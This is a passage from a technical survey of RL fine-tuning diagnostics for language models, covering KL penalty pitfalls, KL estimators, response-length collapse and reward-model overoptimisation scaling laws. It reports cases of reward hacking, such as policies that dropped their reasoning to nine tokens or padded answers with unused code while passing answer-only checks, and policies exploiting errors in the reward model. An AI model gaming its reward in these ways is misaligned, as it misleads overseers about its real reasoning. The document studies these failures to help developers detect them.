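Zyphra generates rollouts and updates the policy on separate groups of processors. The trainer sends new weights to the generators every two updates, even if a response is half written. A long response can therefore begin under one version of the policy and end under a newer one, and the trainer may already be ahead of both. For each token y<sub>t</sub>, the penalty used the log-ratio between the current policy π and the version that had written the token, π<sub>gen</sub>:

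$$l_t=\ln\pi(y_t\mid h_t)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t\mid h_t)$$

The text before the token is h<sub>t</sub>. The software summed these values over the whole response and subtracted the sum from the task reward r:

$$A=r-\beta\sum_t l_t$$

This looks like the usual KL penalty, but the sign of the average is different. A KL divergence averages the log-ratio over text from the model in the numerator, which makes the average positive or zero, so subtracting it lowers the reward. Here the text came from the model in the denominator:

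$$\mathbb{E}[l_t]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0$$

In the pet example, the sign of the average log-ratio depends on which model the words are drawn from. The log-ratio was 1.28 for "cat" and −2.01 for "dog", whose probability fell to 0.10. The average is +0.95 over words drawn from the new model and −1.19 over words drawn from the old model, and subtracting that negative average raises the reward.

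The bonus grows with the number of stale tokens. If the log-ratio averages −0.001 per token and β is 0.01, a 5,000-token response gains 0.05 and a 50,000-token response gains 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The software also applied the adjusted advantage to every token, so stale tokens near the beginning of a response strengthened the update on fresh tokens near the end. Using one generator version for the whole response would stop this mixing, but the bonus would remain whenever that version lagged behind the trainer.

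Washbourne and colleagues considered two partial remedies. One sums the log-ratios separately within each stretch of text that a single version wrote, so that stale stretches don't affect the others. The other divides each stretch's sum by a measure of its staleness. They used neither and instead removed the KL term from the reward. To limit how far the policy moves, they relied on a rule already in their training method, which leaves a token out of the update when the estimated divergence between the policies at that token exceeds 0.1.

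They call their account a working explanation and report no experiment that isolates the cause. The algebra shows that the term rewards longer responses, but doesn't show that this accounts for all the growth in length. The later stability of the production runs adds little support, because most of those runs also gave a bonus to shorter correct answers. Developers with a similar set-up can check for the fault by plotting the penalty against response length. If the average penalty is negative and falls further as responses lengthen, it is rewarding longer responses.

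### Runs in which the explanation disappeared

A check on only the final answer gives the same reward whether or not the response includes reasoning. If reasoning does little to improve accuracy, training provides little pressure to preserve it.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe using GRPO at Meta to train models that decide whether content breaks a policy, with a reward for matching the correct label. In a typical run, explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. The remaining text was often empty of content and led straight to "True" or "False".

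The collapse also distorted the measured rate of factual errors in the explanations. The rate fell during training, but a model that makes fewer statements has fewer chances to make a false one, and Liu, Lu and colleagues concluded that its grounding in the policy had not improved. Any error count per response has this weakness when length is changing, so an error rate per statement would be safer.

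They then added a reward for explanations within a target length range and another for reasoning that met a rubric, as scored by an AI judge or human annotators. The results for one moderation task are below. F1 combines the share of violations the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Reward | F1, Qwen3-8B | F1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
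| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Rewarding length alone did not improve the first model, but adding the rubric improved both models. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the exact gains are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests the quality of the explanation mattered more than its length.

Response length can also rise sharply before it collapses. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded correct predictions and the required format. Near step 24,000, response length shot up and reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while reward returned to about its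 earlier level. Nine tokens were enough for the format markers and the prediction, with no reasoning.

Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, and it was one if they wanted the model to explain its answers. But the model had lost little forecasting accuracy. It was right on 72.7% of the test pairs, counting a pair only if the model chose the same idea in both orders of presentation. A model that first learned from written examples and kept its reasoning scored 71.4%. A third, fine-tuned to give the label with no reasoning, scored 77.1%. The reward curve recovered because the model could pass the check without the reasoning it had dropped.

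A penalty for responses under 600 characters, together with a stronger KL penalty, did not bring the reasoning back. The model repeated three or four sentences and then gave its prediction. Training on reasoning examples before DAPO preserved coherent explanations. After the same initial training, Dr. GRPO still shortened the reasoning over time, often to a superficial claim such as that one idea was "more recent", even when neither description had a date. Removing GRPO's length bias therefore does not protect a model from losing its reasoning. Even so, the Dr. GRPO model scored 67.5% on a test set built by other researchers, the highest of the trained models.

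Responses can also get shorter because the model has become more efficient. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two prompts, one of which described in detail how to reason. The detailed prompt led to shorter responses and similar test accuracy. Models that had first learned from long examples sometimes gave shorter responses during reinforcement learning while their accuracy kept rising.

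### The same accuracy with long and short responses

Response length is less informative because a model can keep writing reasoning text without keeping the reasoning. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested this with the longest increasing subsequence problem. The task is to find the longest sequence of rising values in a list, where entries can be skipped but not reordered. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 it is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is 3. The model also had to identify the entries it had picked, which let the researchers see whether it had found the subsequence or only guessed its length.

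Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO under two rewards. With the first, which checked only the numerical answer, the policy dropped its reasoning after a few updates, and both response length and entropy fell sharply. The second gave 90% of its weight to the numerical answer and 10% to a format that included a reasoning section. With it, response length stayed close to the starting model's and entropy stayed higher than under the first reward.

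The two policies nevertheless ended with similar accuracy, giving the right number more consistently than before but still naming the rows poorly. Nearly all the longer responses contained Python code, compared with 35% of the starting model's responses, but the policy did not work through the code to reach its answer. A developer monitoring length and entropy would have flagged only one of the two runs.

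To find out what the policies were doing instead, Alam and Rastogi predicted the policies' answers from features of the list, such as its size and its longest unbroken rise. The features explained 74% of the variance in the short-response policy's answers, 87% in the long-response policy's, and none in the starting model's. They take this as evidence of shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence than the failure to name the rows and is not conclusive alone, because a model that solved the problem properly would also give answers that such features predict well.

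Rewarding the exact rows instead raised the accuracy of the majority choice among 256 samples from about 8% to 42%, an improvement that preserving response length had not produced. The looser check, which rewarded only the number, still helped on a scheduling problem, where it raised the same accuracy measure from 0.4% to 34%. The comparison of the two original rewards is flawed because the run with the format reward also had a higher limit on response length. Even so, long responses can clearly contain reasoning that has no bearing on the answer.

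### What to measure alongside mean length

Splitting length by outcome is the most direct way to look for the GRPO bias. Growth confined to wrong answers fits the bias, while growth in correct answers on problems that the model used to fail is more likely to be useful. The absolute gap says little, because hard problems tend to produce both long attempts and failures. Chen and colleagues measured average lengths in three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs:

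| Model size | MATH, correct | MATH, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3,792 | 10,485 | 6,987 | 13,401 |
| 7 billion | 3,295 | 14,442 | 7,634 | 19,420 |
| 32 billion | 3,619 | 10,720 | 8,059 | 14,696 |

Because wrong answers are longer on average, mean length can fall when the model gets more answers right. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 92.7% of the MATH problems, which gives an overall mean of about 4,110 tokens. If it solved 96% and the average lengths of right and wrong answers stayed the same, the mean would fall 9%, to about 3,740. Comparing lengths on the same problems, separately for right and wrong answers, removes most of this effect.

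The link between length and failure also causes problems when a learned score replaces the exact check. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), accuracy was 0.92 in the shortest tenth of responses and 0.14 among those that reached the length limit. The learned score also fell with length, even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. Using the uncorrected score as a reward shortened responses by 35%, while applying the strongest length correction lengthened them by 34%. A change in length under such a reward may reflect how the developers adjusted the score.

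Chen and colleagues tried several ways of encouraging longer responses, including a bonus proportional to length. All of them lengthened responses, but only one did so without hurting accuracy. It rewarded words associated with reasoning, such as "wait" and "verify", up to a cap. As responses grew, so did the truncation rate, which is the share of responses that hit the token limit before they finish. A truncated response usually contains no answer to check. Chen and colleagues recommend the completion rate as a critical indicator of quality and describe length as a consequence of improvement, not its cause.

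A high truncation rate also hides further growth in response length, since the mean cannot rise above the limit. Developers can check whether the extra length is useful by letting a sample of truncated responses continue. If many reach a correct answer, the limit is too low for useful reasoning, but if they become unfocused or repetitive, the extra length is wasted.

The spread of response lengths can show a change that the mean does not. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared training with known answers to training that used the model's own majority answer as the label. The standard deviation of response length was similar in both runs at first. It stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with known answers but shrank to between 400 and 650 with majority answers. The narrowing came before a drop in the chance that at least one of several samples was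 correct. Li, Shan and colleagues attribute this to the model settling into a few rigid templates on problems where its answers already agreed.

This makes the spread of response lengths a promising early warning, but the evidence comes from a set-up in which the reward was unreliable. The proposed remedy rewards correct-looking answers whose length is far from the average, so under that reward a wide spread would no longer be good evidence of varied reasoning. In ordinary RLVR, spread may be most useful for interpreting why responses have become shorter. A model that has become more efficient should still write more for a hard problem than for an easy one, whereas the nine-token forecaster wrote the same amount for every pair.

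Reasoning can be merely decorative without any truncation or loss of spread. The policy that filled its responses with unused Python code kept them at a normal length, and a check on the rows, which its reward had ignored, revealed the problem.

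## Measuring how far token probabilities have moved

Drift has to be estimated, because the policy could write far too many responses to average over them all. As Lambert describes, the policy and the reference model process the same rollouts, and the software takes the log-ratio of the probabilities they give each token. Different ways of turning these log-ratios into a measure of drift can produce quite different curves from the same run.

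### Three estimators of KL divergence

Most training software uses one of three formulas, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called k1, k2 and k3. If r is the sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, they are:

$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\ln r$$

So k1 is the log-ratio itself, and k2 is half its square. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The exact KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226 nats. A program that sees one sampled token at a time would get these values:

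| | Common token (90% of draws) | Rare token (10% of draws) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.667 | 4 | 1 | |
| k1 | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 | 0.538 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 | 0.264 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 | 0.462 |

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, so k1 is unbiased. A single draw can still be negative, even though a KL divergence can't be, and the rare token gives −1.386. A slightly negative reading from a small batch is ordinary noise. A reading that stays negative over thousands of rollouts suggests some other model wrote the text, as in the ZAYA1-8B incident.

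k3 reduces this noise by adding r − 1 to k1. In the example r − 1 is −0.333 for the common token and 3 for the rare one, which averages to zero, so the mean stays where it was. The addition is large and positive just where k1 is very negative. And because ln r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never below zero.

k2 is an approximation to k3. If l is the log-ratio, then k3 = l²/2 − l³/6 + …, and k2 keeps only the first term. When the two models are close, the other terms hardly matter. In the example they do matter, and k2 comes out a quarter too low.

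Schulman measured the size of these errors on pairs of normal distributions, with ten million samples each:

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, true KL 0.005 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | 20 times the true value | 1.42 times | 1.42 times |
| Bias, true KL 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 | 2 times the true value | 1.73 times | 1.7 times |

At the smaller divergence, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. Early in training, when the policy has barely changed, a k1 curve may therefore be mostly noise.

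More samples reduce variance but leave bias unchanged. Tang and Munos (2025) found in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that k2 had a lower error than k1 in small samples and a higher error in large samples. In the two-token example, k2 has a smaller expected squared error than k3 up to 45 draws and a larger one after that.

### When k3 is the noisier choice

Based on these results, Schulman judged k3 strictly better than k2. It has since become a common default, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that its variance is not guaranteed to be lower than k1's and can be unbounded. The problem arises from tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability and the policy assigns almost none.

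Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.637 nats. The rare token has an r of 50 and a k3 of 45.1, so it contributes 71% of the average k3 although it appears in only 1% of draws. The standard deviation of k3 is 4.47, compared with 0.46 for k1. A batch of 100 draws misses the rare token 37% of the time, and the average k3 is then 0.19, less than a third of the true value. A k3 curve can therefore stay low and then jump without any change in the policy.

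*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes jumps like these in training diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. Rare, extreme spikes in k3 and its gradient derailed the run, while k2 stayed smooth. The problem may be milder in ordinary models, because diffusion models use an unstable score in place of a response's log-probability, and the exponential in r magnifies that score's errors.

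Amini and colleagues propose a method that avoids most of the noise. Both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so the software can calculate the exact divergence there instead of estimating it from the one token drawn. In the examples above, this would give 0.226 and 0.637 every time. The remaining noise comes from which texts the policy happened to write. The estimate is unbiased, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of k1. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it was the most stable of the estimators they compared. They say the method adds no computation, but it does require the full distributions, and Schulman gives the convenience of storing only one log-probability per token as a reason for sampling. A developer who only wants to monitor drift could run the exact calculation on a small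 share of the rollouts.

### Estimates that double as penalties

The same estimates often serve as the penalty meant to limit drift. A good measurement can still be a poor penalty, because training follows the gradient of the estimate, not its value. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using k1 or k3 as the estimate and either subtracting it from the reward or adding it to the loss.

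| Estimator | Place | Gradient matches that of the KL divergence on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No, it averages to zero | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Both estimators are unbiased, but only one of the four arrangements, k1 in the reward, penalises the quantity being estimated. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient is zero on average, whatever its coefficient. GRPO's original formula puts k3 in the loss. Training was stable with that arrangement in these experiments, but the models trained with k1 in the reward did better, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data. Shah and colleagues' results on bias apply only to rollouts from the current policy. When the rollouts come from an older policy, all four arrangements have biased gradients.

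k2 has the opposite combination of properties. It is biased as a measurement, but according to *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, its gradient in the loss is correct on average when the software treats the whole response as one sample. A developer may reasonably penalise one estimator and plot another. The label "KL" on a chart doesn't tell a reader which estimator it shows, or whether the penalty is holding that quantity down.

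### Which model writes the text

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The usual drift curve averages log-ratios over text sampled from the policy. If the text is sampled from the reference model and the two models are swapped in the formula, the first two-token example gives 0.311 nats instead of 0.226.

The two directions of the divergence respond to different kinds of change. As Lambert explains, the divergence over the policy's text is large when the policy gives high probability to text that is improbable under the reference model. It responds weakly when the policy stops producing something, because the abandoned text no longer appears in the rollouts. In the example where the reference model splits evenly between two tokens, cutting the rare token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the divergence over the policy's text only from 0.64 to 0.69, and its limit is ln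 2, or 0.693. Over the reference model's text, the divergence rises from 1.61 to 2.76 and has no upper limit. A policy that is losing variety can therefore drift a long way with little effect on the usual curve. Detecting this drift requires using the policy to rescore a fixed set of the reference model's responses at intervals.

Published results linking drift to over-optimisation or forgetting hold only for the direction in which the researchers measured drift. The forgetting result that Lambert reports uses the reference model as the first distribution, which is the reverse of the usual penalty.

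The estimators also assume that the right model wrote the tokens. According to the documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, k3 computed on tokens from any other source is still a nonnegative divergence but estimates neither KL. If the reference model had written the tokens in the first example, k1 would average −0.311, and the negative sign would reveal the mistake, but k3 would average 0.689, which would look normal. For the same reason, the log-ratios that DPO computes on its fixed pairs do not average to the policy's KL divergence.

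### Total and per-token divergence

The total KL divergence between two models is the sum, over token positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions, given text from the first model. If training lengthens responses from 200 to 400 tokens while the divergence stays at 0.02 nats per token, the total rises from 4 nats to 8. Responses often get longer for the reasons described in the last two sections, so a rising total may reflect only the increase in length.

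Dividing by length removes this effect, but extra tokens can then dilute the mean. If a 200-token response with a total of 4 nats gains 200 tokens on which the models agree completely, the total is unchanged but the mean drops from 0.02 to 0.01 nats per token. The policy is no closer to the reference model at any of the original positions. This dilution is likely in practice, because probabilities tend to move less at later positions than at early ones.

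The order of averaging also matters. If one response has 100 tokens at 0.05 nats per token and another has 900 tokens at 0.01, averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.014, while averaging the two responses' means gives 0.03. Different teams could report either number as "KL per token". Plotting the total KL, the per-token mean and the mean length together avoids most of the confusion, and a mean over only the first 100 positions of each response is less sensitive to changes in length.

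### Ranking tokens under the starting model

The same mean shift can occur when every token has moved a little or when a few have moved a lot. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a simple method that can tell these cases apart in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which studied what tuning changes when it turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant. They had the tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly the base model ranked the chosen token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

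Across 1,000 examples, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Shifted tokens were few in all three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one tuned with RLHF and two with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Most shifted tokens conveyed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The words that carried the information were mostly unshifted. For instance, in an answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first once it was given the tuned model's opening words.

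That last condition limits what the ranks can show. The base model is given everything the tuned model has written so far, and an unusual opening can make the rest of the answer predictable. Lin and colleagues found that the shifts shrink as an answer goes on, which may be partly because the early tokens have already determined what kind of answer it will be. Two models can therefore have a low share of shifted tokens and still write very different answers on their own.

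Rank also ignores the size of a change, so comparing ranks will not detect a policy that only gives more probability to the tokens it already ranked highest. If the more likely of two tokens goes from a probability of 0.51 to 0.99, the divergence is 0.62 nats but no rank changes. Ranks do change when two tokens at 0.51 and 0.49 swap places, even though the divergence is under 0.001 nats.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both measures on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with GRPO and others to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems. The supervised column shows the copy trained on solutions that the larger model wrote with thinking mode off.

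| | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on MATH-500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence on IFEval | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average rank shift | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| IFEval accuracy (69.2% before training) | 70.0% | 41.4% |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format. When the task was to write a resignation email with a title in double angular brackets, 14 of the GRPO model's tokens changed rank, including the bracket and "formally". A supervised model had 158, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which had carried over from long mathematical solutions. The KL figure shows that this kind of model had moved further but not what had changed, which the list of tokens does show. Because the counts are totals, they exaggerate the contrast if the supervised model's response was longer.

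### A few decisive tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of where in a response RLVR shifts token probabilities. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-tuned versions. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets improbable tokens gain probability faster. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits on the updates. The tuned models wrote 32 responses to each AIME problem, and the researchers compared the full next-token distributions at every position.

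They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from an equal mixture of the two. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, so no single position can dominate. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.063.

On AIME 2024, more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL had a divergence near zero. The main analysis kept only each model's most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%, to match how the responses were sampled. This could hide changes, because if a token's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99, it is the only token kept in both distributions and the measured divergence is zero. But the pattern held with estimates of the full distributions, on other test sets, and with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B shifted many more positions, so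 fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes.

Where the distributions differed, training had mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's most likely token was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Divergence was highest near the beginning of responses and rose slightly again at the end. Token identity was a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the distributions had hardly changed at most of its occurrences.

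To test whether these few positions accounted for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues generated responses using both models. In one experiment, the base model generated the response, except that the tuned model supplied the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the tuned model generated the response and the base model supplied the tokens at those positions. The runs below are for AIME 2024 and use thresholds from 0.03 to 0.08. The counts exclude cases where the replacement was the same token.

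| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Share of response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough for the base model to reach SimpleRL's accuracy, or for SimpleRL to lose it. The researchers also tried stopping the swaps after a set number of tokens and letting the main model finish the response. Accuracy changed gradually as that number rose, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Swapping in DAPO's tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly.

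Part of this result follows from the design. If the tuned model takes over wherever the two models disagree strongly, the combined text must resemble the tuned model's own, and the researchers prove a bound of this kind. But they could not have known in advance how few positions it would take. The experiment doesn't offer a way to get the same gain without training, because the swaps require the tuned model at every step, both to find the positions and to fill them. The reverse experiment may overstate the case a little. On AIME 2025, SimpleRL with base tokens fell below 4%, lower than the base model's own 5.3%, which suggests that switching between models does some harm by itself.

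The researchers then weighted the training signal by how far each token's probability had recently moved. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when they emphasised the tokens whose probabilities had moved most, and to 44.9% when they emphasised those whose probabilities had moved least. These similar gains give little support to the idea that training should concentrate on the tokens that move most.

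### Looking past the mean

For someone watching a run, the difficulty is that very different changes can have the same mean. Consider two 1,000-token responses:

| | Every token moves slightly | Twenty tokens move a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence by position | 0.02 nats at all 1,000 | 1 nat at 20, zero at 980 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.02 | 1 |

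Only the last row shows the twenty tokens. Meng and colleagues saw the same pattern over time in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, where the 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones. Tighter clipping changed fewer positions but moved the most affected ones further, a difference that a mean could easily hide. Changes concentrated in a few tokens may also help explain why Zheng and colleagues saw clear improvements in the 2023 PPO experiments while the KL divergence stayed close to zero.

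High percentiles are therefore worth recording, but they should be calculated from the exact divergence at each position. Percentiles of k3 values from single tokens would mix real shifts with sampling noise, since the same position in the first two-token example can give 0.07 or 1.61. A developer can also record the most shifted tokens with the text around them, and the number of shifted positions per 1,000 tokens, so that longer responses don't inflate the count.

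These measurements don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The sparse shifts in Meng and colleagues' models accompanied a rise in AIME accuracy from 8% to 25% in one run and 45% in another, so an alarm set on the 99th percentile would have gone off in both successful runs. A policy that had learned to open every answer with a phrase its reward model scores too highly could have a similar profile, with large shifts at a few early positions and almost none elsewhere. Reading the shifted tokens will sometimes show that a change is bad, as when "Hmm" and "Wait" appear in a resignation email. It may not help in mathematics, where many of the token swaps that ruined the tuned models' solutions looked like reasonable alternatives to the original tokens.

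## What distance from the starting model predicts

Whether drift is harmful depends on how gold reward changes as the policy moves, and gold reward is expensive to measure with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and held out the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the small models and measured gold reward with the large one.

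They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### Gold reward as a function of KL divergence

With both methods, gold reward first rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, these formulas fit the curves:

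$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here α sets the initial rise and β sets how soon the decline begins. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose reinforcement learning gives α = 1 and β = 0.5. The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 ln d, which is zero when ln d = 1. Gold reward therefore peaks at a KL divergence of e², or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls back to zero when ln d = 2, at 54.6 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training, even though its proxy reward is higher. Gold reward stays within 4% of its maximum from 4 to 12 nats, so stopping slightly early or late sacrifices little of the gain, but a noisy measurement of gold reward will not locate the peak precisely.

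Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their own data, so the best evidence for them is how well they predict data not used to choose them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a distance of 10 nats from the starting model. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very near the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, so results on a single prompt may not follow them. For one riddle, which asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

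Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A rule such as "longer is better" may hold in that data but fail on other responses. Noise in the reward model does not explain the decline by itself. If proxy reward were gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, gold reward would rise half as much as proxy reward instead of falling.

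### Why no single KL limit works

The position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients:

| β, with α = 1 | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold gain at the peak | KL where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 54.6 |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.17 | 28.0 |

At 15 nats, a policy with the first value of β would be just short of its peak, while a policy with the third value would have lost more than a third of its best gain.

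The coefficients change with the set-up. In the PPO runs, larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. More preference data also gave better gold scores, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the peak gold score and to pass it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward.

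Policy size and a KL penalty mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL as the smaller one, though these were the only two sizes tested. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as ending the run sooner. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the hyperparameters.

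Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold reward. This assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Two rounds would then move the peak in the first example from 7.4 to 29.6 nats.

A developer who wants to set a KL limit therefore has to measure gold reward at several checkpoints of a comparable run, and measure it again after changing the reward model, the data or the algorithm. The limit is still only as accurate as the gold measurement. Gao and colleagues' gold reward came from a model, so their curves don't show any gap between that model's scores and what people want.

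### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

DPO produces a similar curve, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tested seven strengths of the constraint on drift. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

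For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with loose constraints did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and degraded less, with little or no over-optimisation at the largest model size. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and got worse almost immediately. Policy size mattered much more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model.

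Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the logarithmic one. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't favor the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the usual training curves would have revealed the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the policy's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs nor its training loss had a visible relation to its win rate. Adding the length correction from Park and colleagues changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not stop the over-optimisation, so the models must have been exploiting more than length.

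### How the KL budget depends on the amount of data

A reward model fitted to more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In it, the gold reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy has to choose a response using what M comparisons have revealed, while staying within a KL budget K of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain cannot exceed

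$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. First, a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), roughly the gain from picking the best of e<sup>K</sup> random responses. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy can't reliably do better than the best of those. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

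If p is 0.01, for example, ln(pM) is 6.9 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.2 for a million. Each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats to the budget, but going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 15%.

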